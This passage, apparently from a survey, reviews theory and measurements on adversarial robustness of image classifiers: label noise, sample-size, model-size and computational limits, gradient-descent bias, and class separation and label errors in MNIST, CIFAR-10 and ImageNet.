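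Adversarial training can also keep a network from fitting wrong labels, because it trains the network to give each example's label to all the points around it, and a wrong label then conflicts with the correct ones nearby. Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A network with standard training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had randomised labels. However, roughly 8,100 of the randomised labels must have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

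When examples are isolated, there may be no conflict to prevent a network from memorising them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves this for a simple type of network when some training examples have no feature that the network can learn. During adversarial training, the network then memorises the random details of at least one such example, and its robust error is close to zero on the training data but about 50% or more on new data.

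Adversarial training may also add wrong labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that labels copied from the original inputs do not quite fit the perturbed inputs, and that this mismatch explains why robust accuracy on new images often declines late in training. Labelling every perturbed input correctly would remove this noise.

All of these methods can mistake a rare but correctly labelled example for a mislabelled one, because in both cases the label differs from those of nearby examples. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassified unusual but correctly labelled training images and test images that closely resembled them, while a standard network classified both correctly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an l2 budget of 0.25 lowered ordinary test accuracy from 95.3% to 92.8%, and a budget of 1 lowered it to 81.6%. Sanyal and colleagues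 attribute part of this loss to the networks' failure to learn rare examples.

The labels of such examples seem to contribute little to robustness. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), randomising the labels of the 5,000 hardest-to-learn training examples before adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy but barely changed robust accuracy. A designer who cares only about robust accuracy on typical inputs might therefore ignore these examples, although the classifier would then do worse on unusual inputs that resemble them. To remove the mistakes but keep the rare examples, the designer needs more information about the individual images, for example from additional annotators.

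## Theorems about what can be learned from clean labels

If the classes are separated by more than twice the perturbation budget, a robust classifier exists. Even when every recorded label is correct, a learner may fail to find that classifier because it has too few examples, too small a model or too little computing time, or because its training method produces a different classifier that fits the same labels.

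### Sample size

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples ordinary and robust learning need. In its main model, inputs have d coordinates, and the two classes, labelled 1 and −1, follow Gaussian distributions centred at θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1. Each input coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). The noise can hide the class in any single coordinate, but it averages out over all of them.

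One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a rough estimate of θ. It then multiplies each coordinate of a new input by the matching coordinate of the estimate, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. For robustness to an l-infinity budget ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the learner can average the estimate over n examples, where n is at least a constant times

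ε²√d

No learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, every method has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, about the same as always giving the same answer.

For example, suppose that there are 10,000 coordinates, that each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, that σ is 6 and that the budget is 0.25. A direct calculation gives these approximate errors:

| Labelled examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
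|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 0.7% |
| θ known exactly | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With one example, the estimate of each coordinate is mostly noise. The errors largely cancel on a natural input, but an attacker can make them add up by moving every coordinate against its weight in the estimate.

The lower bound has a similar explanation. Suppose θ is random. After n examples, the best guess for each of its coordinates is typically about √n/σ in size. If all these guesses are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guessed centre from inputs of class 1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only the training examples. The largest of the d guesses is about √(2·ln d) times the typical one, so the attack works until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2·ln d).

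How many extra examples robust learning needs depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network made it almost as robust to changes of up to 0.1 as the best defences of the time. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with 87% ordinary accuracy. A shortage of examples would produce this gap, but other causes could too.

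### Robust learning for any distribution

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that if a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to learn robustly grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, even in the worst case. The hard cases in the Gaussian model consist of about 2^d possible distributions, so on the order of d examples are enough.

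Other results use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules that answer 1 above some threshold on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. If some rule in the set makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error.

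In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that for some sets of rules with a VC dimension of 1, no learner that must choose a single rule from the set can learn robustly, even though the set contains a robust rule. This limit does not apply to ordinary learning, and it rules out the obvious method of picking a rule that fits every training example under every allowed perturbation. But they proved that an improper learner, which may combine several rules into a classifier outside the set, succeeds for every set with a finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension.

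Two papers removed this exponential cost in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. Both use bagging, which trains many rules on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version uses every subset of the m training examples, and chooses for each subset a rule that fits it under all allowed perturbations. With a VC dimension of v, the proof goes as follows:

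1. Leave out one example and let the rules from all subsets of the others vote. Call the example hard if the vote is wrong at some allowed perturbation of it, and let q be the number of hard examples.
2. For each hard example, at least half of the subsets that omit it give a rule that is wrong at that perturbation. These make up at least a quarter of all subsets.
3. The average rule is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the hard examples, which implies that at least 1/16 of the subsets give rules that are wrong on q/5 or more.
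4. A set of rules with VC dimension v can produce at most about (2.72q/v)^v different patterns of errors on q points. Many subsets must therefore share one pattern with at least q/5 errors.
5. A rule is never wrong on an example in its own subset, so all the subsets with this pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples. Only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets can do that.
6. Steps 4 and 5 are compatible only if q is at most 60v.

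The expected robust error is therefore at most about 60v/m. With a VC dimension of 10, 60,000 examples bring it down to 1%.

This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear rules like theirs have a VC dimension of d, so by the theorem, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for robust learning. On their Gaussian classes, ordinary learning needs only one example, while robust learning needs a number proportional to √d. Robustness can therefore require many more examples on an easy distribution without increasing the number needed on the hardest ones.

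Voting over every subset is impractical, so Montasser's algorithm uses a limited number of random samples of the training set. The number of rules it trains is proportional to a related measure, the dual VC dimension. This equals the VC dimension for linear rules, but can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for other rules with VC dimension v. Montasser also proved that, for some sets of rules, any learner that relies on a subroutine for robust training must call it at least that many times, regardless of the number of examples. With a VC dimension of 10, that can mean 2,047 calls. Each call must also find a rule that fits its data under every perturbation, which may be difficult.

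### Model size

A model also needs enough parameters to represent a robust classifier. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If a model outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move an input by at least 1/L to bring its output from 1 to 0.

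Their theorem covers n noisy examples with d values each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. It assumes that the input distribution concentrates strongly, as the Gaussian does, or is a mixture of such distributions. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average squared error that remains when one predicts the expected label of each input. If a model with p parameters of moderate size has a training error below the noise level by a margin ε, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

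L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For a dataset as large as CIFAR-10's training set, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values, the formula gives the following limits when ε/σ is set to 1:

| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Distance 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

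To see where nd comes from, suppose the labels are random and equally likely to be 1 or −1. In a space where measure concentrates, a function with a small L has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so for at least one of the two labels, it comes close to that label on only about exp(−d/L²) of the inputs. The chance that it fits n random labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

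Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d+1) parameters are enough when the training inputs are far apart. Their model is essentially a lookup table that also covers nearby inputs. It stores every example with its label and puts a smooth bump around each one, with the label as the bump's height.

The theorem applies only when the labels are noisy, so that a model has to memorise labels it can't predict. With clean labels, a simple smooth rule may fit any number of examples. For example, a model with two parameters can use average brightness to robustly separate the dark and bright grey images described earlier. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the difficult part of a real task might act as noise. They expect that a version of the theorem without noise would have to consider how learning algorithms behave as well as what models can represent.

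The Lipschitz constant is also a maximum over the whole space, so a large value shows that the model is steep somewhere, but not that most inputs have an adversarial example nearby.

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If MNIST's 60,000 training images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the effective dimension, which is hard to measure.

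Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded space. It also proves that L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has, because noisy examples with different labels get closer together as n grows. In ten dimensions, this bound doubles each time the number of examples grows by a factor of 1,024. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original rate holds under a weaker form of concentration if the model does not have too many parameters relative to the number of examples. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with weights of any size. None of these results extends the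 law to clean labels that a simple smooth rule can predict.

### Computation

Even with enough examples and a large enough model, finding the robust classifier may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that a linear classifier learns easily, but that any algorithm using only averages over the data needs exponentially many steps to learn robustly. Most common methods, including gradient descent on random batches, use only such averages.

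*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler construction that covers every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Inputs in one class contain an output of the generator, and inputs in the other contain a truly random string. An extra bit at the front of each input encodes its class.

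An ordinary learner quickly learns to predict the label from the first bit and makes no errors on natural inputs. If an attacker can change that bit, the classifier has to rely on the rest of the string, and it would have to break the generator to do better than guessing.

A robust classifier still exists, because the generator's outputs are rare. Suppose the generator stretches 128 bits into 256. It then has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, and only about one random string in a billion lies within 20 flips of any output. A classifier that ignores the first bit and checks whether the rest is within 10 flips of an output therefore withstands almost every attack that changes up to 10 bits. Running this classifier by brute force requires trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds.

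Bubeck, Lee and colleagues chose a generator whose outputs are easy to recognise with a secret key, a pair of large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the key has an efficient classifier, and the number of examples needed in principle to identify the key is only proportional to its length. However, nobody knows an efficient way to extract the key from the examples.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. A classifier with the key can recognise an exact output, but not one with several altered bits. It can try undoing every possible set of changes, but there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to flip 10 bits out of 256. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a program can repair altered bits. In their version, an efficient classifier withstands changes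 to an eighth of all bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The paper also constructs tasks for which a robust classifier exists but none runs efficiently, even if the designer knows everything about the task.

Such tasks may be rare outside cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn by their definition, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would be surprised if natural image classification produced cryptographic tools, and they suggest that efficient methods for natural tasks may exist undiscovered. Their definition of "hard" requires a single efficient attack that defeats every efficient learner, so the converse doesn't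 rule out milder kinds of difficulty.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves both accuracy and robustness on some well-behaved tasks. The paper considers Gaussian inputs and all classifiers that have, for every r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs within l2 distance r of the decision boundary. The algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most ε above the best of these, and which has at most a constant times Kr of inputs within r of its own boundary. The labels may be wrong or ambiguous in any way. Earlier algorithms could match this accuracy but did not guarantee robustness.

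The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels, with an extra variable, a, for the distance an attacker may move the input. The polynomial should be an upper bound on the classifier's score within distance |a| of the input when a is positive, and a lower bound when a is negative. The training labels contain no information about these distances, but a function with this property cannot change faster with the input than with a, and the algorithm can enforce that condition during fitting. Checking every perturbation directly would be intractable in general.

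For small radii, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in d when K and ε are fixed, and it nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms. It is still far from practical. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so an input of 3,072 values would require about 10³⁴⁹ steps.

### Training

The usual way to train a network is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Many networks may fit the same clean labels, and gradient descent favours some of them. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can favour fragile networks even though robust ones exist.

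Both papers study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training with infinitely small steps reaches a low enough loss, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the standard conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Keeping the weights small in this way does not guarantee that the network is robust.

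Suppose each input has 10,000 values, and the inputs form 100 tight groups whose centres are vectors of length 100 at right angles to each other. There are two classes, with 50 groups in each. One network has a neuron for each class, which responds to all 50 groups in that class. Another has a neuron for each group, with a negative bias that keeps it off until an input comes close to that group. Both networks can give every group a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of exactly 1.

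| Network | Total of squared weights | l2 change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class | 0.28 | 10 |
| One neuron per group | 200 | 50 |

The shared neurons need much smaller weights because each weight serves many groups. But an attacker can move an input slightly in the directions of all 100 groups at once, and the effects add up. In the other network, only one neuron is active near each input, so most of these changes have no effect.

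Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks behave like the one with shared neurons. When the data form k groups about √d apart, some network withstands perturbations of size up to √d/8, but training leads to one that can be fooled by perturbations of order √(d/k). The result holds for new inputs as well as training examples, and for networks of any width. The trained network is also highly accurate on unperturbed inputs. A single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the class, fools every network that training could reach on almost every input. When the groups are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be far more robust.

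The theorem requires the groups to be nearly at right angles to one another and not too numerous. Vardi and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for individual training examples, but it covered only training sets with up to roughly as many examples as dimensions. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed the predicted labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets.

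Training can also lead to a robust network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Min and Vidal that this happens on grouped data with a modified type of neuron. But the convergence may be slow. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but the distance left after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t, so halving the distance left after a million steps takes a trillion steps in total.

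In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved that for some classification problems, training a network of any fixed size and shape produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks of other sizes exist. They also described cases in which a good network exists but no algorithm can compute it with probability above 1/2. These results rule out a training method that works for every problem, but they don't show that training must fail on photographs.

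Networks are also fragile before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They proved that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For a typical input with d values, the step is about 1/√d of the input's size, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants.

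The proof shows that the network's output is small and that its slope stays steep near the input, so a short move in the right direction takes the output past zero. "Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, as they are before training. The theorem also assumes smooth neurons, a fixed number of layers and layers that don't widen too quickly. It doesn't involve labels, so it doesn't show whether training on good labels would remove the fragility.

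### With unlimited data

Unlimited correct labels for natural inputs would solve the sample-size problem. In the Gaussian model, the learner's estimate would approach θ and its robust error would become negligible. But for a learner that must choose a single rule from a fixed set, the failure that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found remains at every finite sample size.

More data cannot make a model of fixed size represent a classifier that is too complex for it. If some labels are wrong and the model keeps fitting them, the law of robustness implies that the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the labels are clean and follow a simple smooth rule, the number of parameters needed does not have to grow.

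The cryptographic tasks also remain hard. An efficient learner has time to read only a limited number of examples, and the generator is secure even against a learner that has seen that many. Labelling the strings near each training example would not help, because new inputs contain generator outputs that the learner has never seen. A complete table of labels would let the learner look up every answer, but for the 256-bit generator it would have 2²⁵⁷ entries.

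In Frei and colleagues' setting, the groups can be so tight that each is effectively a single point. A moderately large training set then contains every natural input with its correct label, and ordinary training still produces a fragile network. Labels for the points around each input could change this outcome, since a network that fits all of them is robust by definition. The theorem covers only training on natural inputs, so it leaves open whether adversarial training would find such a network.

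## Measurements of class distance and label error in image datasets

Many of the theorems above depend on how far apart the classes are, how concentrated the inputs are and how many labels are wrong. Researchers have measured all three on the image datasets that most robustness experiments use.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in four datasets are more than 2r apart, as perfect robust accuracy requires. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. They used l-infinity distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column of the table is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the budget up to which the sampled classes stay separated.

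| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Budget the training images allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

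The classes in all four datasets are separated at the usual perturbation budget, though only narrowly in SVHN. Yang and colleagues excluded a few images from these figures. In SVHN, they left out three of 73,257 training images: two identical images with different labels and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three such pairs and two noisy images.

Identical images with different labels are the most extreme conflict, because no classifier can match both labels, even without any perturbation. They are rare. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on making classification more efficient, counted 4 among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10.

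### Why separation allows a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists whenever the classes are separated. The classifier gives each point the label of the closest class member. Suppose the classes are 0.212 apart, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, and an attacker moves an image by 0.031. The image is still within 0.031 of a member of its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any member of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly.

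"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on the image datasets it measured, and that the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods. The most robust networks tested did much worse on new images than on their training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap.

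The proof assumes that the learner has every image that could occur in each class. In practice, a learner has only a sample, so a new image may lie closer to a training image from another class than to any from its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this "misalignment" and argues that it limits nearest-neighbour classifiers even on separated data.

A sample can also make the classes look farther apart than they are. Adding images can only lower the smallest distance between classes or leave it unchanged, and in high dimensions the distance in a sample can be much larger than the true one. If 50,000 images of random static, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image, were labelled by coin flips, the complete classes would overlap entirely, since any image could receive either label. But two random images almost always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values, so the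 closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart, farther than in any of the four real datasets. Photographs resemble each other much more than static does, but the same effect may account for part of the distances in the table.

None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 lies within twice the usual perturbation limit of a training image with a different label, so probably fewer than 0.03% of new images do. Yang and colleagues therefore expect that if the classes do come close somewhere, images there are rare. However, the comparison covers only the distance to the 50,000 training images, not to every possible image of another class.

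### Estimates of concentration

Even if the classes are far apart, concentration of measure could put a small region of errors close to most inputs. How close depends on the distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to estimate concentration from samples. For a given ordinary error rate, the method searches for the error region that grows the least when expanded by a distance r. The size of the expanded region is the lowest error-region risk possible for a classifier with at least that error rate.

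Nobody can search every possible region, so they used simple shapes. For l-infinity budgets, the method works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded parts of the space come first.
2. Group the top-ranked images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Count everything outside the boxes as an error, and adjust the number of images in step 2 until the errors make up the required share.
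4. Count how many held-out images lie within r of the error region.

"Empirically Measuring Concentration" proves that the best region defined by boxes approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes and the sample size grow together. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the paper reports a region that held 14.2% of images before expansion and 29.2% after. A well-known adversarially trained network had a lower ordinary error, 12.7%, but attacks raised its error to 53.0%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the network's error under attack was 10.7% and the estimated minimum was 8.3%, so the network seemed close to the limit.

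Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found error regions that grow far less than those found by the method with boxes. Each region contains all images on one side of a flat boundary, which they proved to be the best shape for certain Gaussian distributions. To place the boundary, their algorithm tries the directions in which the images vary most, because a step of fixed size then passes fewer images. On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, the true minimum after growth at one setting is 84.13%. Their algorithm found a region with 84.18%, while the method with boxes found nothing below 100%.

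| Dataset | Budget | Required ordinary error | Lowest risk found with boxes | Lowest risk found with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Apart from sampling error, a search like this can only overstate the minimum, because it may miss a better region, so the true limits are probably at least as favourable as those in the last column. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' fragility on these datasets. Fawzi and colleagues similarly found that networks were far more fragile than their theorem required.

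A classifier can err on some photographs while most others stay out of an attacker's reach, partly because the pixels in a photograph vary together. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 5% of images, and the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.15. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 shifts a photograph's average brightness by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so about 7.5% of photographs are misclassified either already or after brightening. For random static of the same size as CIFAR-10 images, average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005. The same change is about six standard deviations, enough to cause an error on practically every image.

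### Requiring errors on uncertain images

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the concentration estimates ignore the labels, so relabelling every image would not change them. For two Gaussian classes and l2 distance, they prove that the error region that grows least under perturbation lies at the far end of one class, where even a simple learner would be right. Similarly, no ordinary learner would produce a classifier that fails only on the brightest images. Actual errors tend to fall on images that people also find difficult.

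CIFAR-10H, a set of human votes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, has been used to measure how difficult images are to classify. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the 511,400 votes from 2,571 online workers, about 51 per image, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Each worker sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image after every 20 trials to check that they were paying attention.

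Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of votes for the recorded label) + (share of votes for the most popular other label)

If everyone chooses the recorded label, the uncertainty is 0. If 90% choose the recorded label, cat, and 10% choose dog, the uncertainty is 0.2. It is 1 if people split evenly between the recorded label and one other, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% are above 0.7.

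The average over all test images is below 0.1, but for the images that leading robust networks misclassified, it was between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search for the least-growing error region with the added requirement that its average uncertainty be at least 0.17. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and an ordinary error of at least 8%, they obtained these figures:

| | Robust accuracy |
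|---|---|
| Estimated limit, ignoring labels | 90% |
| Estimated limit, with errors on uncertain images | 82% |
| Best trained network at the time | 66% |

The requirement accounts for 8 of the 24 percentage points between the original limit and the network's result. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for at this error rate, but their search may have missed better regions, so the true limit could be higher. The limit also doesn't apply to classifiers that have a lower ordinary error or whose errors fall on clearer images.

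Another test let a classifier decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty. Excluding these images raised one robust network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. The network had failed on most of them, but they accounted for less than 2 of its 40.5 percentage points of robust error. Nearly all of its failures under attack were on images whose labels people mostly agree on.

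### Mistakes and ambiguity in test labels

People may disagree with a recorded label because it is wrong or because the image has no single right answer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, collected data that help to tell these cases apart. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets of images, text and audio, then showed each flagged example, or a random sample for the largest datasets, to five online workers. The workers said whether the example matched the recorded label, the model's suggested label, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

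| Test set | Errors | Suggested label is right | Neither label fits | Both labels fit | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 (0.15%) | 10 | 3 | – | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 (5.85%) | 318 | 37 | 20 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 2,916 (5.83%) | 1,428 | 293 | 597 | 598 |

The given label is a mistake when the suggested label is right or neither label fits. Such mistakes affect about 3.4% of the ImageNet images, 3.6% of CIFAR-100 and 0.2% of CIFAR-10. The other errors are closer to ambiguity, since the picture shows two things or the workers could not agree on what it shows. These ambiguous cases make up more than half of the errors in CIFAR-10. All the rates are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the labels that the models did not flag. Across the ten datasets, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

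CIFAR-10H gives a similar result for CIFAR-10 without relying on a model to choose the images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the recorded label differs from the most common human vote for 0.8% of the test images. Wrong test labels can therefore explain less than one percentage point of measured robust error on CIFAR-10.

Northcutt and colleagues also found that labelling mistakes are mostly systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Many of the theorems on interpolation assume random noise instead. The systematic pattern is consistent with Paleka and Sanyal's finding that human mistakes do less harm than random ones.

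The distances measured by Yang and colleagues also limit how wrong labels can cause adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. In the simplest theorems, an attacker moves an input onto a training example whose wrong label the classifier has fitted. But every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.22 from any training image with a different recorded label, about seven times the largest perturbation usually allowed. If wrong training labels contribute to networks' vulnerability on this dataset, they must do so by distorting predictions over wide regions, as Paleka and Sanyal suggest.

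The same distances show that separation has little to do with correct labelling. A test image of a cat mislabelled as a dog is also at least 0.22 from every training image labelled "cat". The dataset would count as separated with or without a correction to that label.

### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet has more label problems than the review of flagged images found. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace them to three causes. Many photographs show several objects but have only one label. The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they could accept "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

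Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. They kept the original label wherever a group of models all agreed with it, and asked five people about each of the other 24,889 images. The result, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the remaining 3,163.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, started again from scratch. Seven annotators whom they had trained drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice immediately, with suggestions from models as an aid. In the resulting dataset, ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong:

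- 2,763 images (5.5%) have one correct label, which differs from the original.
- 1,387 images (2.8%) have several correct labels, none of which is the original.
- 1,886 images (3.8%) show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class.

33.3% of all images have more than one correct label. For most of these, the original label is correct but incomplete, so a classifier that names another object in the picture is not really wrong.

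These figures depend on which relabelling is used. Guo compared the two sets, leaving out images about which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure, and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two sets differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, which is more than the share ReImageNet marks as wrong. One likely reason is that ReImageNet lists several objects for many more images than ReaL does, so one of them is more likely to match the original label. Volkov and colleagues warn that their annotators were not experts on wildlife and that the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

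Wrong labels are especially common among the images that are hardest for classifiers. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object.

A perfect classifier would score at most about 89% against ImageNet's original labels, with or without an attack. Experimenters would have to use corrected labels to measure how much of a network's robust error comes from its own mistakes rather than from wrong labels.

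### Points between the images

The relabelling studies cover test or validation images, but networks learn from training images. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about ImageNet's training labels, and they note that its training and validation sets differ systematically. The error rates above are therefore only a rough guide to how many wrong labels a network has fitted.

None of these measurements includes labels for perturbed images. The nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues gives every variant within the budget the same label as the original, but only having people label the perturbed images can show whether that label is still correct. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 while staying within the attacker's budget. That 5 is not in MNIST, so it does not affect the measured distance between the 3s and the 5s.

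## Experiments on artificial data where the true label is always known

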